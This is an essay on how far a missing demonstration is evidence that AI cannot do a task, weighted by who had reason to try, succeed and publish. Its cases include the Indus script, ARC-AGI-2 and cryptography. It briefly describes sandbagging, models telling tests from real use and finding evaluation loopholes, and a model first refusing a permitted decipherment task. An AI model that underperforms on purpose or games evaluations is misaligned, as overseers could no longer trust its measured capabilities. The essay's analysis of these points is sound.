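# What a missing demonstration says about AI capabilities, given who had reason to pay for one

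## Five reasons why a capability may not have been shown

A demonstration is a public, checkable instance of an AI system doing a particular task. Many tasks have never been demonstrated, and people who have to judge what AI can do often conclude that it can't do them. That conclusion is sometimes right, but a demonstration also requires someone to want it, pay for it, do the work competently and publish the result. The more likely it is that someone would have tried, succeeded and published if the task were feasible, the more strongly a missing demonstration suggests that AI can't do it. Incentive-adjusted inference means weighing missing demonstrations this way.

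The first case is the Indus script. Between about 2500 and 2000 BC, carvers in what is now Pakistan and northwest India cut rows of its small signs into stone seals. Nobody today can read them, and as of early December 2026, no AI system had produced a reading that scholars of the script generally accepted.

One possible explanation is that the Indus script cannot be deciphered. Candida Moss writes in National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) that the inscriptions are typically about five signs long, no bilingual text exists, and scholars do not know what language the Indus people spoke. Some researchers doubt that the signs represent a language at all. According to Stuff South Africa's *Cracking the code* (2026), every deciphered ancient language needed an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known related language. Even Linear B, which Michael Ventris deciphered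 without a bilingual text, turned out to record Greek. If the Indus signs have no such anchor, more computing will not help, and the problem is the surviving evidence more than the AI.

The rival explanation is that nobody has paid to find out. Indian government officials have offered $1 million to anyone who deciphers the script to archaeologists' satisfaction, but the prize pays only the winner, and only afterwards. Whoever tries must fund the work and accept the risk that the script is unreadable. Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. A company spending that much has little reason to divert a team for the prize money, though it might for the publicity.

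A capability may also go unshown because the attempts were poor. In November 2026 Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced that he and a collaborator could read nearly two-thirds of the Indus inscriptions with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Raj told National Geographic that when they first asked Claude to try, it answered that the task was impossible without a Rosetta stone. A less stubborn user would have stopped there and reported a failure after one prompt. Raj asked how Ventris had deciphered Linear B, then imitated his method. Claude matched what the signs seemed to depict with words in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and judged that the Tamil names fitted the seals best.

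The result did not hold up well. As a control, Raj had scrambled the signs, which tests whether their order matters but not whether an unrelated language would also yield a reading. Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, put Japanese through the same code and could "read" the same seal in Japanese. So the script still lacks a demonstration. Raj's method was too loose to establish a success, and its failure is little evidence of what a stricter attempt would find.

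Someone may also have succeeded and kept quiet. In November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Research* page summarised an Axios report in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI laboratories held cryptographic "bombshells". AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption at the time. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* confirmed on December 5 that the two companies were restricting access to findings of this kind. The severity of the weaknesses is not public, but the silence in November did not mean that there was nothing to report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about the systems that companies run only internally.

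Finally, the system or its developer may have held back. A model is said to be sandbagging when it deliberately performs below its ability on a test, whether unprompted or because its developer arranged it. According to the same report, it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. This doesn't prove that models hide abilities, but it gives testers less reason to trust a low score. Developers also add filters that block harmful requests and answers, so testing a model through them shows what the filters block rather than what the model can do.

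More than one of these explanations can apply at once. The Indus script may be very hard to decipher and also have had few funded attempts, and a refusal on the first try may have discouraged people who would otherwise have continued.

### What an attempt consists of, and who pays

A language model is a large network of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. They then release the model or keep it in-house. Using the finished model is called inference.

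What the finished model then achieves depends a good deal on its user. The easiest thing to change is the prompt, the text that sets the task. In Raj's case, the model refused at first, but one follow-up question led to a project. A scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts, takes more work because an engineer has to write it and fit it to the task.

A capability may also not have been shown because no one has fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Jack Clark (2023) reports in *Import AI 321* that Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a model from Facebook's parent company, on example answers they had generated with a commercial OpenAI model. They spent about $500 on the examples and $100 on the training. In blind comparisons with the OpenAI model, the resulting model, Alpaca, won 90 times and lost 89. Clark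 called the likeness superficial, and the test was narrow. Still, a model cannot learn very much from $100 of computing, so most of what Alpaca could do was presumably already in LLaMA but had not been shown because no one had paid for the fine-tuning.

The last cost is inference compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a task. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and longer reasoning or more attempts cost more. This cost matters more than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, while earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more data.

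Elicitation is the general term for using these methods to get a model to perform as well as it can. Someone has to decide to pay for it for each task. Companies pay for it in programming because programmers buy the product, but reading Bronze Age seals has no comparable market.

### Four meanings of "AI can do this"

Much disagreement about what AI can do comes from people using "can" in different senses.

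A task is possible in principle, the weakest sense of "possible", if some machine could do it, whether or not anyone has built that machine. Ege Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues for this kind of possibility from the human brain. If a brain can do a task, a neural network should be able to do it running at about 10^15 operations per second. Training the network should take about 10^24 operations (that rate over the billion seconds it takes to reach age 30), as much data as a person meets in a lifetime, and a learning algorithm small enough to fit in the genome. The argument covers only tasks people can do, so it doesn't show that a machine could read the Indus script, which nobody has deciphered.

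A stronger claim is that an existing model could do the task given unlimited spending on prompts, scaffolds, extra training and inference compute. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody spends without limit. One success would prove the claim, but after a failure, a larger sum might still have been enough.

Most practical questions about capability concern what a system can do within a fixed budget. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, shows how much the budget matters. Ordinary people can do the puzzles; each was solved by at least two human testers, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and the best scored 24% at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. ARC Prize, the organiser, did not award the grand prize. Its rules for the following year, in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, set the goal at 85% "within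 the Kaggle efficiency limits", which are the computing caps set by Kaggle, the platform that hosts the contest.

An unclaimed prize with that many entrants is good evidence that nobody could reach the target under the cap in 2025, but not good evidence about what AI could do without the cap. Seven weeks after the contest closed, the startup Poetiq reached 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for under $8 per task, as reported in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Poetiq had adjusted the prompt and the code around the model. The results are not directly comparable, because Poetiq used the public puzzles and the contest a private set, and GPT-5.2 was a different model from those the contestants ran. Still, a reader who knew only that the prize had gone unclaimed would have underestimated what AI could do without the cap. GPT-6.2 Astra has since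 scored 95.8% on the puzzles, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The most demanding sense, by a wide margin, is that AI does the task reliably enough to sell. If a system succeeds once in 20 attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. That is enough for a demonstration if a person or a program can easily pick out the good answer. As a product without such a check, the system would fail 19 out of 20 customers.

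A model may have a capability that no one has turned into a product, because a product must also be reliable and satisfy regulators and insurers. Suppose that no hospital has bought a general-purpose model to diagnose patients without a doctor checking its work. Hospitals would save a great deal by doing so, and many companies would like to sell to them. The missing product is therefore strong evidence that no system is dependable enough yet, or at least that none has satisfied regulators and insurers, but it is weak evidence that no existing model can diagnose a difficult case as well as a physician. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems have been more accurate than physicians in some simulated settings, but lack the reliability and consistency that clinical use requires.

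The same report lists things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI "cannot" do, including solving mathematical problems that need novel insight. The list gives no price or level of effort. It drew on evidence from before December 2025, when people still asked why AI had made no discoveries, and by November 2026 AIAIAI.FYI was listing a Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Newer models may account for most of that change, so it does not show that the models of 2025 already had the ability, but readers could not tell from the word "cannot" whether they did.

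### Capability overhang

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, used the term "capability overhang" for abilities that models may have but nobody has yet seen. The term appeared in Clark's newsletter in March 2023, the week OpenAI announced GPT-4. Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface", and expected users to discover the rest together over the following years. Clark called the applications then on view "the comparatively dumb ones".

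OpenAI has since used the phrase differently, in *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), to mean the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. The company measured this gap by how much reasoning its models performed for each person. Among subscribers to the same plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median user. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the gap by the value that people, businesses and countries actually capture. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, took up the same theme after the Davos meeting. In a passage that Simon Willison (2026) quotes, the analyst Benedict Evans calls such talk a way to avoid admitting that the product lacks a clear market.

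Evans's objection has some force against OpenAI's version, because people may use the tools lightly if they have little need for them. It does not apply to Clark's version, which concerns abilities that nobody has found yet. OpenAI concedes that its usage figures do not measure the most the tools can do. From here on, "capability overhang" is used in a sense close to Clark's, to mean ability that existing models, methods or hardware already allow but that nobody has yet brought out.

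### Who reasons from absences

Forecasters often treat a missing demonstration as evidence of a missing capability. Erdil argued in March 2025 that AI algorithms must still be inferior to the brain's in many domains, because the computing and most of the data were already available and yet no AI system had shown superhuman capabilities. That inference is fairly safe, because several rich companies were trying to build such a system and would have wanted to publicize it. Erdil also criticized, much more harshly, forecasters who treat AI's current abilities as a guide to the next decade's, including the economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024, Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. He started with the roughly 20% of American work, by wages, that language models might affect, and kept only the 23% of it that would be worth automating at current cost,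 leaving 4.6%. That may be a sound estimate of what AI can do at a given price, but Erdil objected that it leaves out every task AI could not yet do at all.

Investors face the same question that OpenAI and Evans disagree on. If a company's models have no visible use in some industry, the models may be bad at the work, or nobody may have built the product yet. These two explanations imply very different valuations for the company.

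Safety evaluators, unlike most forecasters, need to know that a model cannot do something. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They did this without waiting for a demonstration. Regulators often have less information than developers. The report describes their position as an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. For weapons, that evidence could take a long time to appear, because a responsible laboratory will not build one to show that a model can help, and anyone who does build one has good reason not to publish.

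## Calculating how much an absence should count

A common objection to reasoning from a missing demonstration is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, by Matthew Brewer, traces this slogan to an 1895 dispute over how foreign boulders had come to lie in parts of England. Henry Howorth objected to the leading theories, which held that glaciers had carried them, because he could see no sign of the ridge of debris that a glacier leaves where it stops. The geologist Thomas Sheppard answered with the slogan, which he credited to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell argued the other way when he rejected a rival theory that required the sea to have covered the land. He reasoned that a sea would have left traces "in innumerable localities all over the country", and geologists had found very few.

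Both arguments can be sound. Geologists could easily overlook one ridge, but they could hardly overlook the traces of a whole sea.

In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober analysed missing evidence using the law of likelihood, which says that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. The ratio of the two probabilities (the likelihood ratio) measures by how much. Sober's example was the search for fossils intermediate between two living species. Suppose an expedition has a 30% chance of finding such a fossil if the species share an ancestor and a 10% chance if they don't. Finding one then favours common ancestry by 3 to 1. The chances of finding none are 70% and 90%, so finding none favours separate ancestry by 9 to 7. Whenever finding something would support a hypothesis, looking and not finding it must count against that hypothesis at least a little. Sober thought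 the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" survives because the effect is often tiny, and then "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference" (quoted in Brewer).

This calculation applies only when someone has looked. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a comment on Sober's paper, distinguishes an expedition that completed its dig and found no fossils from one whose truck broke down on the way. The second expedition's failure to find fossils is not evidence about whether there are any. Many demonstrations of AI capabilities are missing because nobody tried to produce them, so their absence is uninformative in the same way.

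Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, reaches the same result through Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability after an observation. A cabin owner who looks out and sees no bear tracks in the snow should think it less likely that a bear visited recently. Stephens attaches three conditions: the owner was not already certain that a bear had come, tracks are more likely with a bear than without one, and the owner takes account of everything else they know. If a friend staying in the cabin covers up every track, the absence of tracks is not evidence about the bear. The same is true if the owner never looks, because the chance of seeing tracks is then about zero whether or not a bear came. Stephens adds that the argument gives only the direction of the change and not its size, and a decision about AI depends on the size.

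### The formula

To find the size, replace the bear with the claim that a task is feasible and the tracks with a public demonstration. "Feasible" here means feasible for a given system within a fixed budget. If the task is feasible, a demonstration still requires three things:

- Someone makes a serious attempt, meaning one that really spends about that much. Call the chance of this *a*.
- The attempt succeeds. Call the chance of this, given an attempt, *s*.
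- Whoever succeeded publishes the result. Call the chance of this, given a success, *p*.

The chance of a demonstration is then *a* × *s* × *p*. Multiplying is legitimate even if the three are connected, because each is the chance of one step given the steps before it. If the task is infeasible, and if nobody ever accepts a false demonstration, the chance of a demonstration is zero. So:

P(no demonstration, if feasible) = 1 − *a·s·p*

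P(no demonstration, if infeasible) = 1

The likelihood ratio is the upper line divided by the lower one, which leaves 1 − *a·s·p*. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by this ratio, where the odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of feasibility afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − *a·s·p*)

If the cabin owner never looks, *a* is zero, and if the friend covers the tracks, *p* is zero. In either case the multiplier is 1, so the odds don't change. For an AI task, *a* depends on who stood to gain from trying, *s* on how well those who tried elicited the model's abilities, and *p* on whether they were free and willing to publish. A model that deliberately underperforms lowers *s*.

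### Two worked cases

Suppose two tasks each had a 50% chance of being feasible before we considered the missing demonstration. If either is feasible, a serious attempt at it would succeed 80% of the time, and 90% of successes would become public. The tasks differ only in who would want the result. Software companies would pay well for one, so *a* is 0.9. The other, such as reading Bronze Age seals, has no customers, so *a* is 0.1.

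For the commercial task, *a·s·p* is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, so the multiplier is 0.352. Odds of 1 to 1 become 0.352 to 1, a probability of 0.352/1.352, or 26%. For the task without customers, *a·s·p* is 0.072 and the multiplier is 0.928, so the probability falls only from 50% to 48%. "If AI could do this, we would have seen it" is therefore a fair argument about the commercial task, but it has almost no force for the task without customers.

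The same figures show how likely each explanation of the absence now is. Of 1,000 tasks like the commercial one, 500 would be feasible. People would leave 50 of those without a serious attempt, fail at 90 through poor work, and succeed at 360, of which they would publish 324 and keep 36 quiet. Our task is not among the 324 published successes, so we can exclude them. That leaves 676 tasks, of which 500 are infeasible, 50 untried, 90 tried badly and 36 done in secret. Dividing each number by 676 gives the left-hand column below, and the same count for the other task gives the right-hand one.

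| Explanation of the absence | Commercial task (*a* = 0.9) | Task without customers (*a* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | 74% | 52% |
| Feasible, but nobody seriously tried | 7% | 47% |
| Feasible, but tried badly | 13% | 1% |
| Feasible and done, but unpublished | 5% | under 1% |

If the commercial task is feasible after all, the most likely reason nobody has demonstrated it is that the attempts were bad, so a sponsor should pay for better elicitation. If the other task is feasible, it is almost certainly undemonstrated because nobody has tried, so even an ordinary competent attempt would be informative.

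The three factors are worth keeping apart even when only their product affects the odds. Many people would try to break a widely used code, so let *a* be 0.9 again and *s* 0.8, but suppose that only one success in ten would become public. The product is 0.072, the same as for the task without customers, and feasibility again stands at 48%. This time, though, 34 of those 48 points belong to "done, but unpublished", which should matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to replace the code.

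The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who was 90% sure that the commercial task was feasible should still be 76% sure after accounting for the absence, and someone who was 10% sure should drop to about 4%. An absence can outweigh a strong prior opinion only if all three factors are high. To count 20 to 1 against feasibility, *a·s·p* would have to reach 0.95, which requires about 98% on each factor.

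Assuming that nobody accepts a false demonstration makes little difference for the commercial task. If one failed attempt in ten passed for a success, the probability that the task is feasible, given no demonstration, would be 27% instead of 26%. The assumption would matter if people were more likely to mistake a failure for a success than to publish a real success. An absence would then count slightly in favour of feasibility, because apparent demonstrations would be more common when the task was infeasible, contrary to Stephens's condition.

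### When people disagree about the inputs

The weak point of the calculation is that *a*, *s* and *p* are judgments, and Strevens thinks this is what the slogan is really about. Once someone finds a fossil of an intermediate form, everyone has to agree that the form existed, because without it the chance of finding the fossil would have been zero. If an expedition finds nothing, everyone can agree that this counts against the form to some degree. How much it counts depends on where the animal lived, what ate it, how often such animals leave fossils and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and scientists disagree about all of these. Strevens calls evidence objective to the extent that people agree on the probabilities behind it, and by that standard absences are usually not very objective. He argues that agreeing that an absence counts against the form is worthless without agreeing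 on how much, because nobody can tell whether the form probably never existed or "we have not looked nearly hard enough".

Evidence from AI demonstrations is lopsided in the same way. One checkable success is enough to show that a task is feasible, but without one, people can still disagree about three numbers.

Strevens offers this as an interpretation of the slogan and does not defend it as a rule. Taken strictly, it would mean that fruitless searching could not count as scientific evidence unless the searchers had covered every possibility, which Strevens grants is "a rather extreme doctrine". An investor or a regulator could not work under it. People who disagree about some of the factors can still reach a useful conclusion, because the product *a·s·p* cannot exceed its smallest factor. If both sides accept that the chance of a serious attempt was at most 0.1, the multiplier is at least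 0.9 whatever they think about *s* and *p*, and a probability of 50% cannot fall below 47%. Agreeing that one factor is very low is therefore enough to establish that an absence means little, but it is much harder to establish that an absence means a lot, because people have to agree that all three factors are high.

Brewer makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the likelihood account gives absences too little weight. It counts them as significant evidence only where people strongly expected to find traces, but scientists also rely on them without that expectation. Brewer's example is the date at which the Earth's crust began to move in plates. Many geologists think that certain rocks form only when plates move. Blueschist needs the temperatures and pressures found where one plate slides beneath another, and ophiolites are pieces of ocean floor that moving plates have pushed onto land.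 Apart from a few older ophiolites, these rocks appear in the record only from about a billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern has inferred that the present episode of plate movement began no earlier. Rocks that old often fail to survive, so on Sober's account the gap might seem too weak as evidence to matter. Brewer replies that treating it as evidence is still useful, because geologists who believe in an earlier start now have to explain the gap. They have proposed that blueschist eroded away, that a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster, or that early plate movement did not produce blueschist at all. Geologists can investigate each of these proposals.

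This is a good reason to look into an absence, but not to lower a probability. One can learn a lot by asking why no AI system has read a set of seals and still leave the probability at 48%. Brewer's geologists are, in effect, estimating the missing factors. If they could show that blueschist would have survived, the gap would become strong evidence on Sober's account too.

### Attempts that share a flaw

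Stern argues that erosion did not remove the evidence, and the argument carries over to AI. Erosion affects blueschist, ophiolites and rocks formed at ultra-high pressure differently. If it had destroyed most of them, their abundances should not rise and fall together over time, but they do. Brewer points out that some other process might have destroyed all three equally. The absence of the three rock types therefore counts as three pieces of evidence only if a different process would have been needed to remove each one.

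Failed attempts at an AI task are weaker evidence that the task is infeasible when every team used the same method. Suppose ten teams try, and each has a 20% chance of success if the task is feasible. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Now suppose all ten use the same method, which has a 25% chance of suiting the task. If it does, each team has an independent 80% chance of success, and if it doesn't, they all fail. Each team's overall chance is still 20% (0.25 × 0.8), but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 25%, the same as for about 1.3 independent attempts.

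Let *s* be the chance that at least one team succeeds, and keep *a* and *p* at 0.9. Ten independent failures would lower a 50% probability of feasibility to 22%, while ten failures with a shared method would lower it only to 44%. In practice, the shared flaw could be an old model, a badly built scaffold, a filter that blocks the answer or a standard prompt. If a hundred people each asked Claude once to read the Indus script and gave up at the refusal that Raj first met, together they would have learned very little more than one person could have.

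### Failures over time

So far we have treated the search as a single event. But many tasks stay undone for decades while people keep trying, which raises the question of how far each further year without success should lower expectations. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson worked this out for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. The method is of more lasting use than the forecasts, which predate most of the recent progress and deliberately ignore how close existing systems have come to AGI.

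Davidson starts from a rule that Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2), as if one had seen one success and one failure before starting. Researchers founded the field of AI in 1956 and had not built AGI by the end of 2020. Counting each year as a trial, that makes 64 failures, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the following year and a 20% chance by 2036. It also implies that the founders should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, although very ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast.

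Davidson's remedy is to let the user choose the starting assumptions. One is the first-trial probability, *f*, the chance of success that one would have given the very first trial. The other is the number of "virtual successes", *v*, which controls how quickly failures change one's mind. It is as if one had already watched *v*/*f* trials, of which *v* succeeded. Adding *n* real failures gives:

chance of success on the next trial = *v* / (*v*/*f* + *n*)

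With *f* = 1/2 and *v* = 1, this is Laplace's rule again. In a worked example from *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's shorter account of the same work, *f* = 1/100 and *v* = 1 give a chance of 1/164 after 64 failures and a 9% chance of AGI by 2036. A higher *v* represents a firmer opinion. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), 100 failures lower an initial 1/100 to 1/200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 if *v* is 10.

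The harder a task seemed beforehand, the less each failure should lower the estimated chance of success. If *f* is 1/1000, 64 failures lower it only to 1/1064, because that many failures were expected anyway. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was a reason not to put the chance of AGI by 2036 much above 15%, but could not justify a figure below 5%. Anyone who gave a lower figure must have thought AGI extremely hard from the start or had other evidence, such as a low opinion of the systems of the time.

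The link with feasibility is clearer if we allow that AGI may be impossible. Davidson's central estimate gives this an initial probability of 10%. With *f* at 1/300, Davidson's preferred value, AGI, if possible, would still have had an 82% chance of not arriving in 64 yearly trials. The 64 failures therefore multiply the odds that AGI is possible by 0.82, just as an *a·s·p* of 0.18 would, and raise the probability that it is impossible only from 10% to 12%. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures would raise it to 88%, because an absence is much stronger evidence against feasibility when success was expected early.

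Choosing *f* is the hardest part of the calculation, and *f* affects the result more than any other input. Davidson looked at how often science has reached comparably ambitious goals, how rarely a technology has transformed work and society, and how long mathematicians have taken to settle notable conjectures. Davidson used these comparisons to estimate a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 per year, but calls the judgments behind it highly subjective.

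### What counts as a trial

A calendar year is a poor unit of effort, because some years see far more work than others. Davidson therefore also defines trials by growth in researchers and in computing. In the researcher version, one trial is 4% growth in the field, roughly the usual annual growth of a research field, so a year with 2% growth counts as half a trial. According to Davidson's preferred source, AI research grew 11% a year, or nearly three trials. In the computing version, one trial is a 20% increase in the computing that developers use for their largest system.

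Davidson uses proportional growth because returns diminish. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years counts for as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 depends a good deal on the unit used for a trial. It is 4% when trials are calendar years, 8% when they depend on researchers, and about 10% when they depend on computing, or 15% if one also gives half the weight to a later starting date. Faster growth in researchers or computing means more failed trials in the past but also more chances in the years ahead, and here the added chances outweigh the added failures.

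For a neglected task, only the years in which someone was paid to work on it should count as attempts. Suppose a problem has been open for 30 years but was funded in only three of them, and a funded year initially seemed to have a 1 in 20 chance of success. Counting all 30 years as failures would lower the estimate for the next funded year to 1 in 50, while counting only the three funded years would lower it to 1 in 23, slightly below the initial estimate.

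Dividing the same effort into smaller trials shouldn't change the estimate, but under Laplace's rule it does. The rule gives a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years if each trial lasts a year, and 99% if each lasts a month. Davidson avoids this by adjusting *f* to the trial length, for example so that the total chance of success in the first 20 years is 10% however long each trial is.

### Whether there is such a thing as a first trial

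Davidson's method also needs a date to start counting from. Epoch AI notes that very early dates are a problem. People have wanted to automate their work since antiquity, and a model with a constant chance per year would give an ancient inventor the same chance of building AGI as a modern laboratory. Davidson deals with this by giving early years less weight, in proportion to the population or economic growth of the time.

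One commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, considers the problem fatal, arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial", let alone derive the chances of all later trials from it. On this view, early attempts at an invention have essentially no chance, but once the prerequisites exist, success soon becomes almost inevitable. Thousands of ancient Greeks working for centuries would not have produced an electric light bulb, so their failures would have been no evidence about whether one was possible.

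Another commenter replied with the example of Edison, who tried thousands of plant materials as filaments before carbonized cotton worked. If he had tried carbonized cotton first, it would have worked right away, so each trial was something like a lottery ticket. The critic agreed that this was true of Edison's own search, but said the search was only the short final part of a long history. Inventors had been making incandescent lamps for decades, and the first patent came about 40 years before Edison's.

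Davidson had anticipated part of the objection and tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades its results were within a factor of two of the simple model's. That agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain. With AI, observers often know something about how many remain, because they can see which AI model people used and what it could already do.

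The light-bulb argument suggests when it is reasonable to assume a constant chance of success per trial. Edison tried different filament materials in much the same lamp. Trying different prompts and scaffolds on one model resembles that search, so it makes sense to count the failures as long as the attempts don't all share a flaw. Attempts spread over ten years of successive models are more like the long history of electric lighting. If the early models had no real chance, their failures are almost no evidence about the newest one, and the count should start again when a much more capable model appears.

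## Judging whether anyone had reason to pay

Of the three factors in the formula, *a*, the chance of a serious attempt, is often the easiest for an outsider to estimate, because prices and budgets are easier to find than a laboratory's unpublished results. Seven questions help, in this order:

1. Who would gain from a success? If you can't name a buyer, or at least someone who would enjoy the fame, start with a low *a*.
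2. How much would they gain?
3. How much of the gain could they keep? A company can charge for a tool that writes software. Whoever deciphers the Indus script gives the reading away on the day of publication.
4. What would a serious attempt cost, including the cost of checking the answers?
5. Who has the skill and the access? The task may need a specialist who rarely uses AI, or a model that its developer restricts.
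6. Is there a cheaper substitute? If people or ordinary software already do the job well, an AI system has to beat them before anyone will pay for it.
7. How long has the task been worth attempting? If the first suitable model came out two months ago, nobody has had time for a one-year project.

The money questions combine into one comparison, between the sponsor's expected gain and the cost of the attempt. Suppose a result would be worth $10 million to the world, the sponsor could keep 2% of that, and the sponsor puts the chance of success at 10%. The sponsor's expected gain is then $20,000. If the attempt costs $50,000, the sponsor will decline, although the expected benefit to the world is $1 million, 20 times the cost.

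The 10% in this example is the sponsor's estimate, which may be wrong. If most experts think a task is hopeless, few people will fund an attempt, however valuable success would be. The missing demonstration is partly a result of the experts' opinion, so it can't be strong evidence that they are right.

### Twenty-dollar bills and central banks

The case for a high *a* comes from economics. If a task were feasible and profitable, the argument goes, someone would have done it already. In an old joke, one economist points to a $20 bill on the pavement, and another replies that it can't be real because someone would have picked it up. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, thinks the second economist would be right in some places. A bill on a quiet street may well be real, but one that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station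 is probably fake or glued down.

The stock market is the book's best example of a place where someone would already have taken an easy gain. Investment firms pay people with physics doctorates large sums to find mispriced shares, and more if they succeed, and these people learn quickly whether they were right. Thousands of traders can act on a pricing error without anyone's permission, and the trades that profit from it also correct it. An amateur who thinks a large company's shares will predictably rise 5% in two months should therefore doubt the prediction before doubting the market price.

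Yudkowsky contrasts this with the Bank of Japan, which some economics bloggers thought was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. Only the bank could change the money supply, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. An outsider who knew better couldn't profit either, because share prices already reflected the bad policy. So even a mistake this costly could last for years.

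*Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, a post on LessWrong, disputes that Japan's later experience bore out the gain claimed in the example. This bears on whether the bank was wrong, but the point about incentives still holds, because it requires only that nobody would have been rewarded for correcting the bank if it was wrong.

In the stock market, unlike at the Bank of Japan, the people able to act keep much of the gain, and others can step in if they don't act. The size of the gain alone is a poor guide to *a*. A task worth a trillion dollars to the public may have a lower *a* than one worth $10 million to a company that can start immediately.

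Many tasks also need two parties. A later chapter of the book describes a simplified academia in which every project needs a scientist, who wants citations, and a funder, who wants prestige. A project that would save many lives but earn neither doesn't get done, and a public-spirited scientist or funder can't do it alone. Work on ancient seals has the same difficulty if no one has both knowledge of the seals and a computing budget.

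The book also describes a patient whose winter depression had not responded to the usual treatment, half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp. Her husband, the book's author, searched for trials using much more light and found none. He doubted that researchers had much to gain from running one, so he did not conclude that the idea was bad. He hung about 130 bulbs around their home, and her depression mostly lifted. One patient without a control group proves little about the treatment, but trying it took far less effort than arguing about why nobody had.

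This reasoning is easy to abuse, as the book warns, because anyone can think of an incentive problem to explain away any gap. A low *a* should be supported by evidence other than the absence itself, such as a budget, a count of contest entrants or the price of an attempt. Some of these figures are public for AI.

### What AI companies pay for

AI companies have reason to pay for coding ability both because they can sell it and because they can use it to build better AI. Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, though that covers everything the company sells. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's plan as using AI to build better AI, with the warning that the company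 will lose to rivals if it fails. A company with that plan would pay for coding ability even if it had no customers for it.

Much of the money goes into training environments, which are practice settings such as a copy of a website or a folder of faulty code. A model attempts tasks there, a program grades the results, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and the startups that supply them. Environments for coding and mathematics were the most common. Those for office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, were growing fast, and one interviewee thought those for mathematics might be shrinking. A founder said that laboratories favour "what's valuable and what is quantifiable".

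Nobody has published a full breakdown of this spending by subject. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The investment firm Wing VC estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected that to grow three- to fivefold in 2026. Even five times that estimate would probably fall well short of $1 billion, so the totals are uncertain. But demand for training material is rising. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, an interviewer put the annualised revenue of one supplier, Mercor, at $2 billion, double what it was about four months earlier, though Mercor also sells other kinds of training data.

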